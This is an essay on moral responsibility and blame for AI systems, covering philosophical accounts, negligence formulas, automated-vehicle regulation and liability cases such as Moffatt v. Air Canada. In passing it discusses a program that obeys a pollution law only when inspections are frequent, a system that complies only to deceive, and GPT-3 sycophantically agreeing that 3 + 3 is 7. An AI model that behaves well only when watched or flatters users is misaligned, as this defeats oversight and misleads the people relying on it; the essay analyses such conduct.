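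Simple programs seem to lack something besides computing power that responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a program that has learned to play the video game Space Invaders. The program has a kind of control, because it adjusts its moves to the situation, and a kind of knowledge, because it has learned which moves earn points. But nobody would praise it for saving the Earth's cities. It has no sense of right and wrong, no long-term projects, no ability to choose its aims and, presumably, no consciousness. A language model comes closer, since it can discuss right and wrong and may change its answer when someone gives it a moral argument. Whether that amounts to recognising moral reasons depends partly on what else changes its answers.

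### Companies as a model

Companies offer a precedent for holding a non-human entity responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organised groups can be responsible for their actions, over and above the responsibility of their members.

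A group can make a decision that none of its members would make alone. Suppose three ferry managers have a rule that a ship sails if a majority of them approves the doors, a majority approves the weather and a majority approves the load.

| | Doors safe? | Weather safe? | Load safe? | Safe to sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
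| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company sends the ship out even though every manager thinks it is unsafe. The managers may still be at fault for adopting or following a bad rule, but none of them made the judgement the company acted on.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this argument to AI. He proposes three conditions that any agent must meet to be responsible:

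- It can make judgements about what is right and wrong, and act on them.
- It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over which option it chooses.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions through bodies such as an ethics committee, and outsiders can challenge its decisions with moral arguments. List sees no reason in principle why a computer could not meet them too. One objection is that people must be responsible for what AI systems do because they build them. List replies that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. But he does not think we can blame a machine just because no person seems fairly answerable for a harm, however convenient that would be, since we don't blame a hurricane when nobody else is at fault.

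List acknowledges that a company may be able to respond to moral arguments only because it contains people who can, whereas an AI system contains no people. He answers that the ability matters, not how the agent acquired it. That is reasonable in principle, but while companies may show that a group of moral agents can itself be a moral agent, they provide no evidence that software can become one on its own. In 2021, List did not think that any existing system had.

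He nevertheless suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems meet his conditions or someone else accepts full responsibility for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replied that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

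### Consciousness, punishment and understanding

List's conditions do not mention consciousness, which some philosophers consider essential to responsibility. One of their arguments is that sleepwalkers can perform complicated actions but do not seem to be to blame for them. A common explanation is that consciousness makes information available throughout the mind, so sleepwalkers cannot use all their values and knowledge to guide their actions. If that is why consciousness matters, an AI system that shared information just as widely might not need to be conscious.

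Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One reply is that we do know other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. The narrower argument is harder to refute but weaker, since there are hardly any non-humans that everyone agrees are moral agents. Moral agency could also require consciousness even if consciousness is hard to check.

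In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. An AI system normally owns nothing, so courts cannot fine it the way they fine companies.

How serious this is depends on the purpose of blame. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that its only purpose is to improve future behaviour, so the responsible agent is whoever a punishment or reward would usefully influence. Developers can change a system's behaviour by lowering its reward in training, which might count as punishment in Schlick's sense. R. Jay Wallace objected that such theories leave out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at the particular agent who did wrong. Even Schlick's approach would favour blaming the developer rather than the machine if fining the developer would prevent more harm than retraining one system.

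Gudmunsen accepts that machines can be moral agents in principle but thinks that they usually aren't. Developers can make a system follow people's moral judgements, but the system is then deferring to those people, like someone who returns a lost wallet only because a friend told them to. A system that developed its own values would be more autonomous, but it might not respond to moral reasons at all. Gudmunsen suggests that artificial organisms might evolve both autonomy and the ability to respond to moral reasons. However, children also learn morality from others. Adults presumably differ from obedient children because they can question what they learned, and a trained system might acquire that ability too.

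### Is meta-reflection enough?

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) offers a test that does not require looking for beliefs or consciousness inside a machine. The test builds on resource rationality, the idea of making the best use of limited resources. Meta-reflection is the capacity to keep using whichever available method is best for a goal as the agent's constraints change.

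Suppose a program has to plan a route through five addresses and can check one route per second. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible routes. With 10 seconds, its best method may be to go to the nearest remaining address each time. With 2 minutes, it can check every route. If given the extra time, a program with meta-reflection would switch to checking every route, while one without it would keep choosing the nearest address.

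Fleig-Goldstein connects this capacity to blame through the idea of normative commitment. Someone committed to a norm may break it, but is prepared to accept criticism and try to do better. He argues that meta-reflection towards a goal is sufficient for commitment to it, because an agent that adapts to every obstacle and uses every opportunity is doing its best, whatever happens. He also argues that it is necessary, because an agent that gives up as soon as conditions change was never committed.

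Commitments vary in strength. Someone who eats meat only when starving is more committed to veganism than someone who also eats it to be polite. On this view, an agent is responsible if its commitment to the relevant norms is strong enough.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models already have some weak commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while the later GPT-4 kept to the correct answer. However, training on similar exchanges could also have taught GPT-4 to resist such pressure, without any general ability to adapt. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another elephant. He says that a system that cannot correct an error someone has pointed out lacks the commitment that responsibility requires.

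The waste program casts doubt on the claim that meta-reflection is sufficient. If inspections are frequent, the program will obey the pollution law, and it will find new ways to do so when treatment prices or its computing time change. Fleig-Goldstein would count this as a limited commitment to the law, as he does when a system recycles only to deceive people. But the program would never criticise itself for polluting when nobody was watching. It obeys the law as a means to profit and does not treat it as binding. Fleig-Goldstein also accepts that a sufficiently resourceful toaster could be committed to toasting bread, and that even a stream finding its way around rocks might have a very weak commitment.

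The claim that meta-reflection is necessary faces a dilemma. People often fail to switch to the best method, as when they collect too much evidence in the moving-dots experiments, so if the capacity for meta-reflection had to be perfect, hardly anyone would be committed to anything. If a partial capacity is enough, almost everything has one, and whom we blame depends on how much of it we require. Fleig-Goldstein says that society has to set this threshold for practical reasons, as it does with the voting age.

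People who don't care about morality pose a more serious problem. A fraudster might understand exactly why lying to pensioners is wrong but have no commitment to honesty. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, he is incompetent rather than blameworthy, although society may still lock him up. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that his theory has no room for agents who are competent but irredeemably blameworthy. Most people would say that the fraudster's indifference makes him *more* blameworthy. Fischer and Ravizza can explain this, because they require an agent to be able to recognise and act on moral reasons, but not to be committed to them.

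Meta-reflection is therefore probably neither necessary nor sufficient for blame. It is more useful for suggesting experiments. Researchers can remove the inspectors, allow less time or add a misleading instruction, and see whether a system still follows the norm.

### Who made an unstable choice?

The preference tests create a further difficulty, because some models change their choice when researchers swap the order of the options. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) says that an agent controls an action if its intention makes the difference to what it does. This means that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances. He argues that a computer can meet this standard even if its chips are deterministic, provided its goals and beliefs explain its behaviour better than its circuits do.

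Suppose a program buys policy A for its owner when A comes first on the page, and policy B when B comes first. Reversing the order changes the purchase, even though the circumstances remain similar in every way that should matter. A's position on the page can therefore explain the purchase, but an intention to buy A cannot, and position is not a reason of any kind, moral or otherwise. List acknowledges that inconsistent answers to different prompts count against the view that a model has stable beliefs and goals, but he does not think they settle the question.

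The same model can be stable in other choices, as GPT-4o was when it clearly preferred one option to the other. A model might therefore have enough control for blame in clear cases but not in close ones. But two options between which the model has little preference, such as treatments with different side effects, may be very different for the person affected. People are also sensitive to order, but someone who learns this can read a list twice before choosing. A model that started rereading lists after a single warning, and continued in new tasks, would be a better candidate for responsibility than one that only apologised.

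It is also unclear which thing we would be blaming. List says that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer it runs on, just as it belongs to a person and not to their brain. With a language model, the "whole system" could be one of several things:

- **The conversation** in which the model made the choice. It may be over before anyone notices the harm, so blaming it would achieve nothing.
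- **The trained network.** It may be running thousands of other conversations at the same time, and would have chosen the other policy in any that listed the offers in reverse.
- **The finished product**, including its instructions, memory and tools. This is the most plausible candidate, because it lasts and includes any checks on the model's choices.

But the company that sells the product decided which checks to include. If it knew about the order effect and could have corrected for it, we can blame a person or the company without first deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

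### Whom do people blame?

Members of the public sometimes form views on this question while philosophers still disagree about it. Lima and colleagues ran two online surveys in the United States, with about 200 participants each, on bail decisions. The cases came from real records in Florida. In one survey, an AI program or a human advised a judge, and in the other, an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human, and rated statements such as "the AI program should be blamed" on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

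Participants gave AI programs and humans similar ratings for blame, causing the outcome and owing compensation. Ratings for blame and compensation were low for both. Participants thought humans had more of the authority, skill and duty needed for the task. They praised human judges more than AI judges, by 0.46 points on average, but praised human and AI advisers about equally.

Participants rated answerability highest. They wanted an AI that made the decision to justify it as much as they wanted a human judge to, and expected only slightly less justification from an AI adviser than from a human one. This expectation may be easier to meet because it does not depend on whether a machine can deserve blame.

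The surveys have several limitations. Participants were younger, more educated and much more liberal than the American public, and no court was using an AI judge. Lima and colleagues also warn that their results partly conflict with studies of medical systems and self-driving cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues, for example, found in 2020 that people blamed drivers more than automated cars when both made mistakes. The bail surveys were done before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since. Participants also could not blame the developer or the court that chose to use the program, and might have blamed the AI less if they could.

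## When do limits excuse a bad decision?

Limits excuse a bad decision when the agent could not have avoided them and used its time and information with reasonable care. They are a much weaker excuse when the agent, or the company that built it, chose them. To judge a particular case, we also have to decide whether to compare the decision with the ideal choice, the choice a careful person would have made, or the best choice the system could have made with its resources.

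### Three standards for the same mistake

Suppose a hospital program has two seconds to check each prescription. It approves a drug that harms a patient, although the patient's 900-page medical record mentions an earlier bad reaction. An ideal agent would have considered the whole record. A careful pharmacist would have read the summary and the latest notes, which fill the first 20 pages. The program can read 200 pages in two seconds.

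If the warning is on page 5, the program falls short of all three standards. If it is on page 150, a careful pharmacist would have missed it too, but the program had time to find it. If it is on page 700, only an ideal agent would have found it in time.

The ideal standard helps show what a better decision would have been, but it is a poor guide to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees a child fall into a lake and freezes for a moment from stress. An ideal agent would have helped at once, yet few people would blame the witness for a second's delay.

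Negligence law usually compares people with a "reasonable person", not an ideal agent. As von Kriegstein notes in *The Radical Behavioral Challenge and Wide-Scope Obligations in Business*, the reasonable person is an ordinary human being with common sense, and so has ordinary human limits.

The third standard is close to bounded optimality, which compares a program with the other programs its machine could run. *The responsibility of bounded agents* suggests that a moral code adjusted to an agent's computing abilities might also clarify how to judge people with impaired self-control. But when we judge machines this way, a weaker computer gets an easier test. A program that could read only one page in two seconds would be excused for missing the warning on page 5, so a hospital could lower the standard by buying cheaper equipment. We therefore also have to ask whether anyone should have used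 that machine for the job.

### Limits that someone chose

Ignorance is a good excuse if a reasonable search would not have turned up the missing fact, but not if the agent avoided finding out. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings sent to him, and a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely. They argue that the doctor's decision should be judged by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings, and that the driver's decision should not be judged by what the driver believed either.

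Lack of time works in the same way. Having only half a second to react excuses a driver if another car swerved in front of him, but not if he was following too closely. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's rule for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, prevents this by requiring a minimum gap. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front.

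Some limits are harder to escape. In experiments that von Kriegstein cites, researchers told people, including professional accountants, that they were auditing a company for either its buyer or its seller. The two groups interpreted the same information differently, even with strong incentives to be objective. If auditors cannot be objective, and "ought implies can", they seem to have no duty to be objective.

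The business ethicists Kim, Monge and Strudler reply that "can" refers to what an ideally rational agent could do. Von Kriegstein objects that this reading lets us condemn the auditors without telling them how to do better. He thinks the duty to be objective applies only if you take on an audit, so someone who cannot be objective can turn down the work or set up safeguards against the bias. He also warns that much of the research on such biases is disputed, and that the biases may make fair judgement harder but not impossible.

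His answer suits AI systems well. If a language model cannot stop favouring whichever option comes first, its developer can correct for the order or avoid using the model for decisions where this bias could cause harm.

### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. They compare what the agent did with each of the other actions it could have taken. For one alternative, the degree of blameworthiness for a harm is:

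δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm, or 0 if it would not have lowered it. The term c is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or 0 if it would have cost less. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it sets how much costs count as an excuse. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

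Suppose the hospital program could have run a longer check that lowered the probability of harm from 0.31 to 0.01, at an extra cost of 2. If N is 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.3 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.24. If N is 100, the cost hardly affects the result, which is 0.294. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of N to whoever is judging.

The cost can be money, effort, time or danger. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can be close to N, so Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0. The definition applies to each harm separately. In another example, six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring cost, 0.8 for the sixth.

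When c reflects computing time, the same omission can become more blameworthy as computers improve. If a new chip makes the longer check ten times faster, c falls from 2 to 0.2 and the degree of blameworthiness rises from 0.24 to 0.294.

Delay can also cause harm. If the patient is bleeding and waiting for the longer check would raise the probability of harm by 0.2, the check lowers that probability by only 0.1 overall. With the original cost of 2, blameworthiness falls to 0.08. If waiting would do more harm than the check prevents, deciding quickly was right and blameworthiness falls to 0.

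The definition takes the cost from the agent's own utility function, which a program's developer may have written. By setting the cost of the longer check to 9.5, the developer would reduce the program's blameworthiness to 0.015 without changing anything for the patient. An outside judge should therefore use the actual cost of the computing time, just as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace the lazy doctor's beliefs with better ones.

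The formula also doesn't determine whether to use the ideal standard or a more realistic one. For example, a safe holding a patient's medicine might open only if an agent enters the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, with one attempt allowed. The agent enters 3 and the safe stays shut. If we use the probabilities of a logically omniscient agent, another digit was certain to work at no extra cost, so the agent's blameworthiness is 1. If we give each digit a probability of 1/10, no other digit was a better choice, so its blameworthiness is 0. The second answer is clearly fairer, but the formula gives it only because we chose those probabilities.

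Groups are a further problem because a group can be much more blameworthy than any of its members. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. Each may have good reason to think the others will overfish whatever he does, so his restraint would change little and his blameworthiness is low. As a group, though, they could have prevented the collapse, and their blameworthiness is close to 1. The same could happen if a developer, a hospital and a pharmacist each skip a check because they expect the others to ignore its result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

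### When is it careless to stop thinking?

Degrees of blameworthiness leave out how bad the harm is. A 0.3 reduction in the chance of a bruise counts as much as a 0.3 reduction in the chance of a death. The American judge Learned Hand included the size of the harm in a formula for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. A person is negligent, on his account, if they fail to take a precaution and:

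B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm.

Thinking can be a precaution too. Suppose a program can run up to three checks, each costing $2, to reduce the risk of a $10,000 loss. The first lowers the probability of the loss by 0.001, which is worth 0.001 × $10,000 = $10, so skipping it is careless. The second lowers the probability by another 0.0003, which is worth $3, so the program should run that as well. The third lowers it by a further 0.0001, which is worth only $1, so the program can reasonably skip it, even if the loss then happens.

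This is almost the same calculation as the value of a computation in metareasoning, except in whose losses it includes. If the program's owner would bear only a tenth of the 10,000 loss, the first check is worth 1 to the owner, and a program that serves only the owner's interests will skip it. Hand's formula also includes the other 9,000.

The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same omission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame for skipping the first check cannot exceed 0.001, because the check would have changed the outcome's probability by only that much. Skipping it is clearly negligent by Hand's formula, and would waste 8 million over a million similar decisions. Hand's formula is the better guide to how much checking designers should build into a system that makes the same decision many times.

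Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the numbers. A person making one decision will rarely know that a check lowers a risk by 0.001, and finding out could take more effort than the check itself. A developer who can test a program on many thousands of cases can estimate such figures much more easily. Deciding how to value a death or an injury is harder, and more testing does not settle it.

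### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators of automated cars have had to make the idea of a careful person testable. A UNECE regulation requires an automated lane-keeping system not to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. It sets specific requirements for some situations, and in others the system must limit the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

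An annex describes how to simulate such a driver in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In the first of two models, the driver can only brake, not steer. When another vehicle cuts in, the model works like this:

| Step | Value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The other vehicle drifts from the centre of its lane | More than 0.375 metres | Research in Japan |
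| The driver recognises the risk | 0.4 seconds | Driving simulators in Japan |
| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later | Common data in Japan |
| Braking builds up to 0.774 g | Another 0.6 seconds | Experiments in Japan and by the US road safety regulator |

The regulation's model driver brakes at 0.774 g, which slows a car by about 27 kilometres per hour every second. If this driver could avoid a collision, the regulation treats the collision as preventable.

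Suppose a car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when another, travelling at 30, starts to move in front of it. The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres a second, so it shrinks by 9.6 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, and by another 7.0 metres before the two speeds match. The driver needs a gap of about 16.5 metres to avoid a collision. An automated car with the same brakes that reacted in 0.2 seconds would need only 8.6 metres.

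If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver crashes, but the automated car does not have to. UNECE notes that automated systems may prevent some collisions that count as unpreventable by human standards. A separate clause requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The model driver is therefore a minimum standard, but its exact numbers make it much easier to test a car against than a general duty to avoid every collision it safely can.

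The second model represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It scores each gap from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). If 30 metres would be safe and 20 metres unsafe, a gap of 25 metres scores about 0.5, and the driver brakes moderately. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research service, criticises models in which drivers either brake hard or do nothing, because they ignore the way careful drivers anticipate trouble.

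Neither model matches real drivers very closely. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. One model usually braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three of the cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the drivers. Because the drivers had avoided a crash in every case, the test could not reveal crashes that a model would have prevented. The late braking is still a concern, because a car could match that model and do worse than the people it is supposed to equal.

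### Britain's standard and the new global rules

Britain has adopted nearly the same words but does not specify a model driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law also uses this standard to judge whether a person is driving safely.

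The Act's second aim is for automated vehicles to make British roads safer overall, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Automated cars could meet the first aim but not the second if they drove as safely as careful people but mainly replaced train journeys, because there would be more traffic and possibly more deaths.

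In June 2026 the government published draft principles on five themes, including how a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to road conditions. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

Also in June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in general, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They require automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

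The draft global regulation set no numerical limits on performance, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would instead present a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They would also have to define the roads, weather and traffic in which the car is meant to drive. This second requirement is much like von Kriegstein's advice to auditors, because a car that cannot drive safely in snow can meet its obligations by not driving in snow.

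Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers could compare their cars with a simulated driver or with data on real drivers, as long as they explain their choice. This avoids holding every car to one set of reaction times from Japan. It also lets manufacturers pick a comparison that makes their cars look good, so the strictness of the standard depends largely on how closely regulators examine the explanation.

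### Should a machine only have to match a careful person?

The human standard is a good starting point because it gives a pedestrian the same protection whether a person or a program is driving. It is also stricter than average human driving, because it requires the care and competence of a good driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Requiring perfection would keep every automated car off the road, including those that would save lives.

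However, machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people. The 12-metre gap shows that a human standard can excuse a crash that a machine could easily have prevented. A human standard can also miss dangers that careful people rarely cause. The model driver in Regulation 157 always notices the other vehicle and differs from a machine mainly in reaction time. A car that brakes in 0.2 seconds but occasionally fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle needs a different test. If the fault is in its software, every car running the same version may share it.

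An average can hide such failures. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents warned the British government that overall comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Suppose human drivers kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians over some distance, while automated cars kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrians are in more danger. Regulation 157 partly deals with this by requiring manufacturers to show that the system does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, but this works only for scenarios that someone has thought to include.

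The human standard is therefore best used as a minimum, with Hand's formula used to determine how much more the manufacturer should do. Suppose faster braking software would cost 50 euros per car and, over the car's life, lower the chance of a crash causing 1 million euros of damage by 1 in 10,000. The software would prevent 100 euros of expected damage per car, so leaving it out is careless even if the car already brakes as well as the model driver. If the software cost 500 euros, leaving it out could be reasonable, although an ideal car would have it.

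What a manufacturer has learned since releasing the car matters too. A careful person who narrowly avoids hitting a cyclist will probably drive differently afterwards. Under the new global rules, an automated car cannot rely on software that modifies itself during driving, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer therefore has to learn from incidents itself, and the draft that Sidley describes would require it to monitor its cars, investigate incidents and report them. The manufacturer may have a good excuse if a car hits a cyclist because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found, but it will need a much better excuse if another car with the same fault hits someone a year later.

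## Who answers when a machine decides for others?

A manufacturer that leaves a known fault in its cars is answerable for the crashes that fault causes. It is harder to say who is answerable when a machine's decision causes harm that nobody intended or could have predicted. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Most supposed gaps in compensation and answerability close once we ask who set the machine's limits and who put it to work, but gaps in moral blame are harder to close.

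### The argument for a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, and that they control it only if they know enough to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns acts on rules that its manufacturer did not write and its operator cannot inspect. Neither has enough control to be responsible, so he concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

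Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the goals developers give AI systems with contracts, which can never cover every situation. Developers cannot be sure what a system is optimising, even if it optimises very well, and more careful programming would not remove the problem.

Robert Sparrow, whose argument about punishing machines came up earlier, applied a similar idea to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, the officer who sent it did not pick the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

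### Three replies

One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular harm, as the owner of an aggressive dog can be without knowing whom it will bite. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tests that fit this reply. Culpability requires that someone acted freely and actually knew the relevant facts. Negligence requires that they caused the damage and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence.

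Suppose a bank's lending program learns to refuse people who apply at night, because such applicants missed more payments in its training data. Nobody at the bank knew about this rule, so nobody is culpable. But learning programs are well known to pick up irrelevant patterns, and the bank could have tested for them, so it may well be negligent. Matthias's argument is strongest against a charge of culpability and much weaker against a charge of negligence.

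Another reply is to assign duties in advance. Mo and colleagues describe tables that list, for each kind of event, who does the work, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. The bank could name a manager who must explain every refusal and can reverse it. This works well for answerability and compensation, which people can agree to take on, but not for blame, because being named in a table does not make a manager guilty.

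Other philosophers accept that some gaps are real. In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people who have been harmed look for a wrongdoer to punish and there isn't one. We already live with this after many accidents, and an insurer can pay a victim without finding anyone to blame. The danger is that the public will demand a culprit anyway and blame whoever was nearest to the machine.

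### Two factories and a river

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a pollution example to show that gaps can also arise without any machine. It defines someone as responsible for a harm if the harm happened and they had an option that would have prevented it *whatever anyone else did*. In the example, 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and factories A and B both release all they have at the same time.

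| Held by A | Held by B | Who is responsible for the dead fish? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A, because the fish would have lived if A had held back |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Both, because either could have saved the fish |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither, because the other factory's release was enough |

The last row is a responsibility gap. It gets smaller if the factories decide in a fixed order. Suppose A goes first and B sees what A did. If A holds back and B releases its pollutant, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. Traffic rules that make one driver give way to another work the same way.

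If A releases its pollutant, there is still a responsibility gap. A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because B might have killed them anyway. But A could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for nobody being responsible. They prove that when any number of parties decide in sequence, once each, someone is always responsible at some level. But checking how many levels a particular arrangement needs can take an impractical amount of computation.

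The definition is too narrow to account fully for blame. If A releases 20 kilograms and B releases nothing, A alone kills the fish, yet it is still only second-order responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degrees of blameworthiness give a more sensible answer. If A thought B was as likely as not to hold back, A would have halved the risk to the fish by holding back too, so its blameworthiness is 0.5 before allowing for costs.

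Still, the example fits many uses of AI. Suppose a hospital program harms patients if either its developer supplies a faulty model or the hospital gives it outdated records, so neither can guarantee safety alone. Responsibility is much easier to trace if the developer has to hand over its test results before the hospital connects its records. A hospital that connects outdated records to a sound model is then responsible for the harm, and a developer that supplies a faulty model is at least responsible for the responsibility gap.

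Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility into shares. In their example, two automated vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first had braked, it would have had a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop. The second would have had a 60 per cent chance. Each vehicle's share is the amount by which its failure to brake raised the probability of a crash, averaged over the cases in which the other brakes and does not brake:

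- **First vehicle.** If the other brakes, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.6. If not, it rises from 0.2 to 1. The average increase is 0.64.
- **Second vehicle.** If the other brakes, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.2. If not, it rises from 0.6 to 1. The average increase is 0.24.

The first vehicle has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The remaining 0.12 belongs to nobody, since the vehicles might have crashed even if both had braked.

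As with the hospital's cheaper computer, this method rewards less capable machines. If the first vehicle's owner had fitted worse brakes, so that it too had a 60 per cent chance of failing to stop, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. The calculation therefore has to start earlier, with the choice of brakes.

### Who sets the machine's limits?

People choose most of an AI system's limits and can usually foresee the likely effects of a limit, even when they cannot predict individual decisions.

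| Limit | Who usually sets it | Example of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training | Developer | Selling a model for ranking job applicants despite knowing that it favours whoever comes first |
| Time or tokens for reasoning | Developer and deployer | Allowing two seconds for a decision that needs a minute |
| Information | Deployer | Giving a welfare program last year's income records |
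| Permissions | Deployer | Letting a program that answers questions also close accounts |

This weakens Matthias's argument. A welfare office may not be able to predict which family its program will wrongly refuse, but it can predict that old income records will lead to wrong refusals. The office should answer for those refusals as it would if an overworked clerk had used the same records. The developer's main duties are to find out what its system cannot do and to tell the deployer. A deployer that was never told about an order effect, and could not reasonably have discovered it, has a good excuse.

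Whoever limits a machine's reasoning should also count other people's losses, as Hand's formula requires. A shorter reasoning budget saves the welfare office money, but a family may lose its rent money as a result.

Organisations often respond to such worries by having a person check the machine's decisions, but that person's rationality is bounded too. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a proper check takes five minutes. In eight hours the overseer can check 96 decisions. If she picks them at random, she will see about one of the 10 harmful ones. If she tries to check all 1,000, she has 29 seconds for each and will probably approve most without understanding them.

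An overseer who takes the blame for a system she hardly controls is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It would be fairer to hold the overseer responsible for checking carelessly when she had the time, and her employer responsible for how much she had to check. The employer can direct her attention to decisions that are unusual, serious or hard to reverse, and can slow the program down if she can't keep up even with those.

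### Liability law

Courts and legislators have mostly looked for a person or company to pay and avoided the question of whether a machine can be blamed. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said passengers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

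Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that idea, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit many similar cases.

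The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, which sensibly allows for a customer's limited time. Burgess (2026) instead argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding whether to accept it. That works well between companies, because the firm that runs an AI agent can refuse to carry out a language model's suggestion, and Burgess gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for it. But he also gives the end user final responsibility for using the service at all, which would be hard on someone like Moffatt, who had no practical way to tell that the chatbot was wrong.

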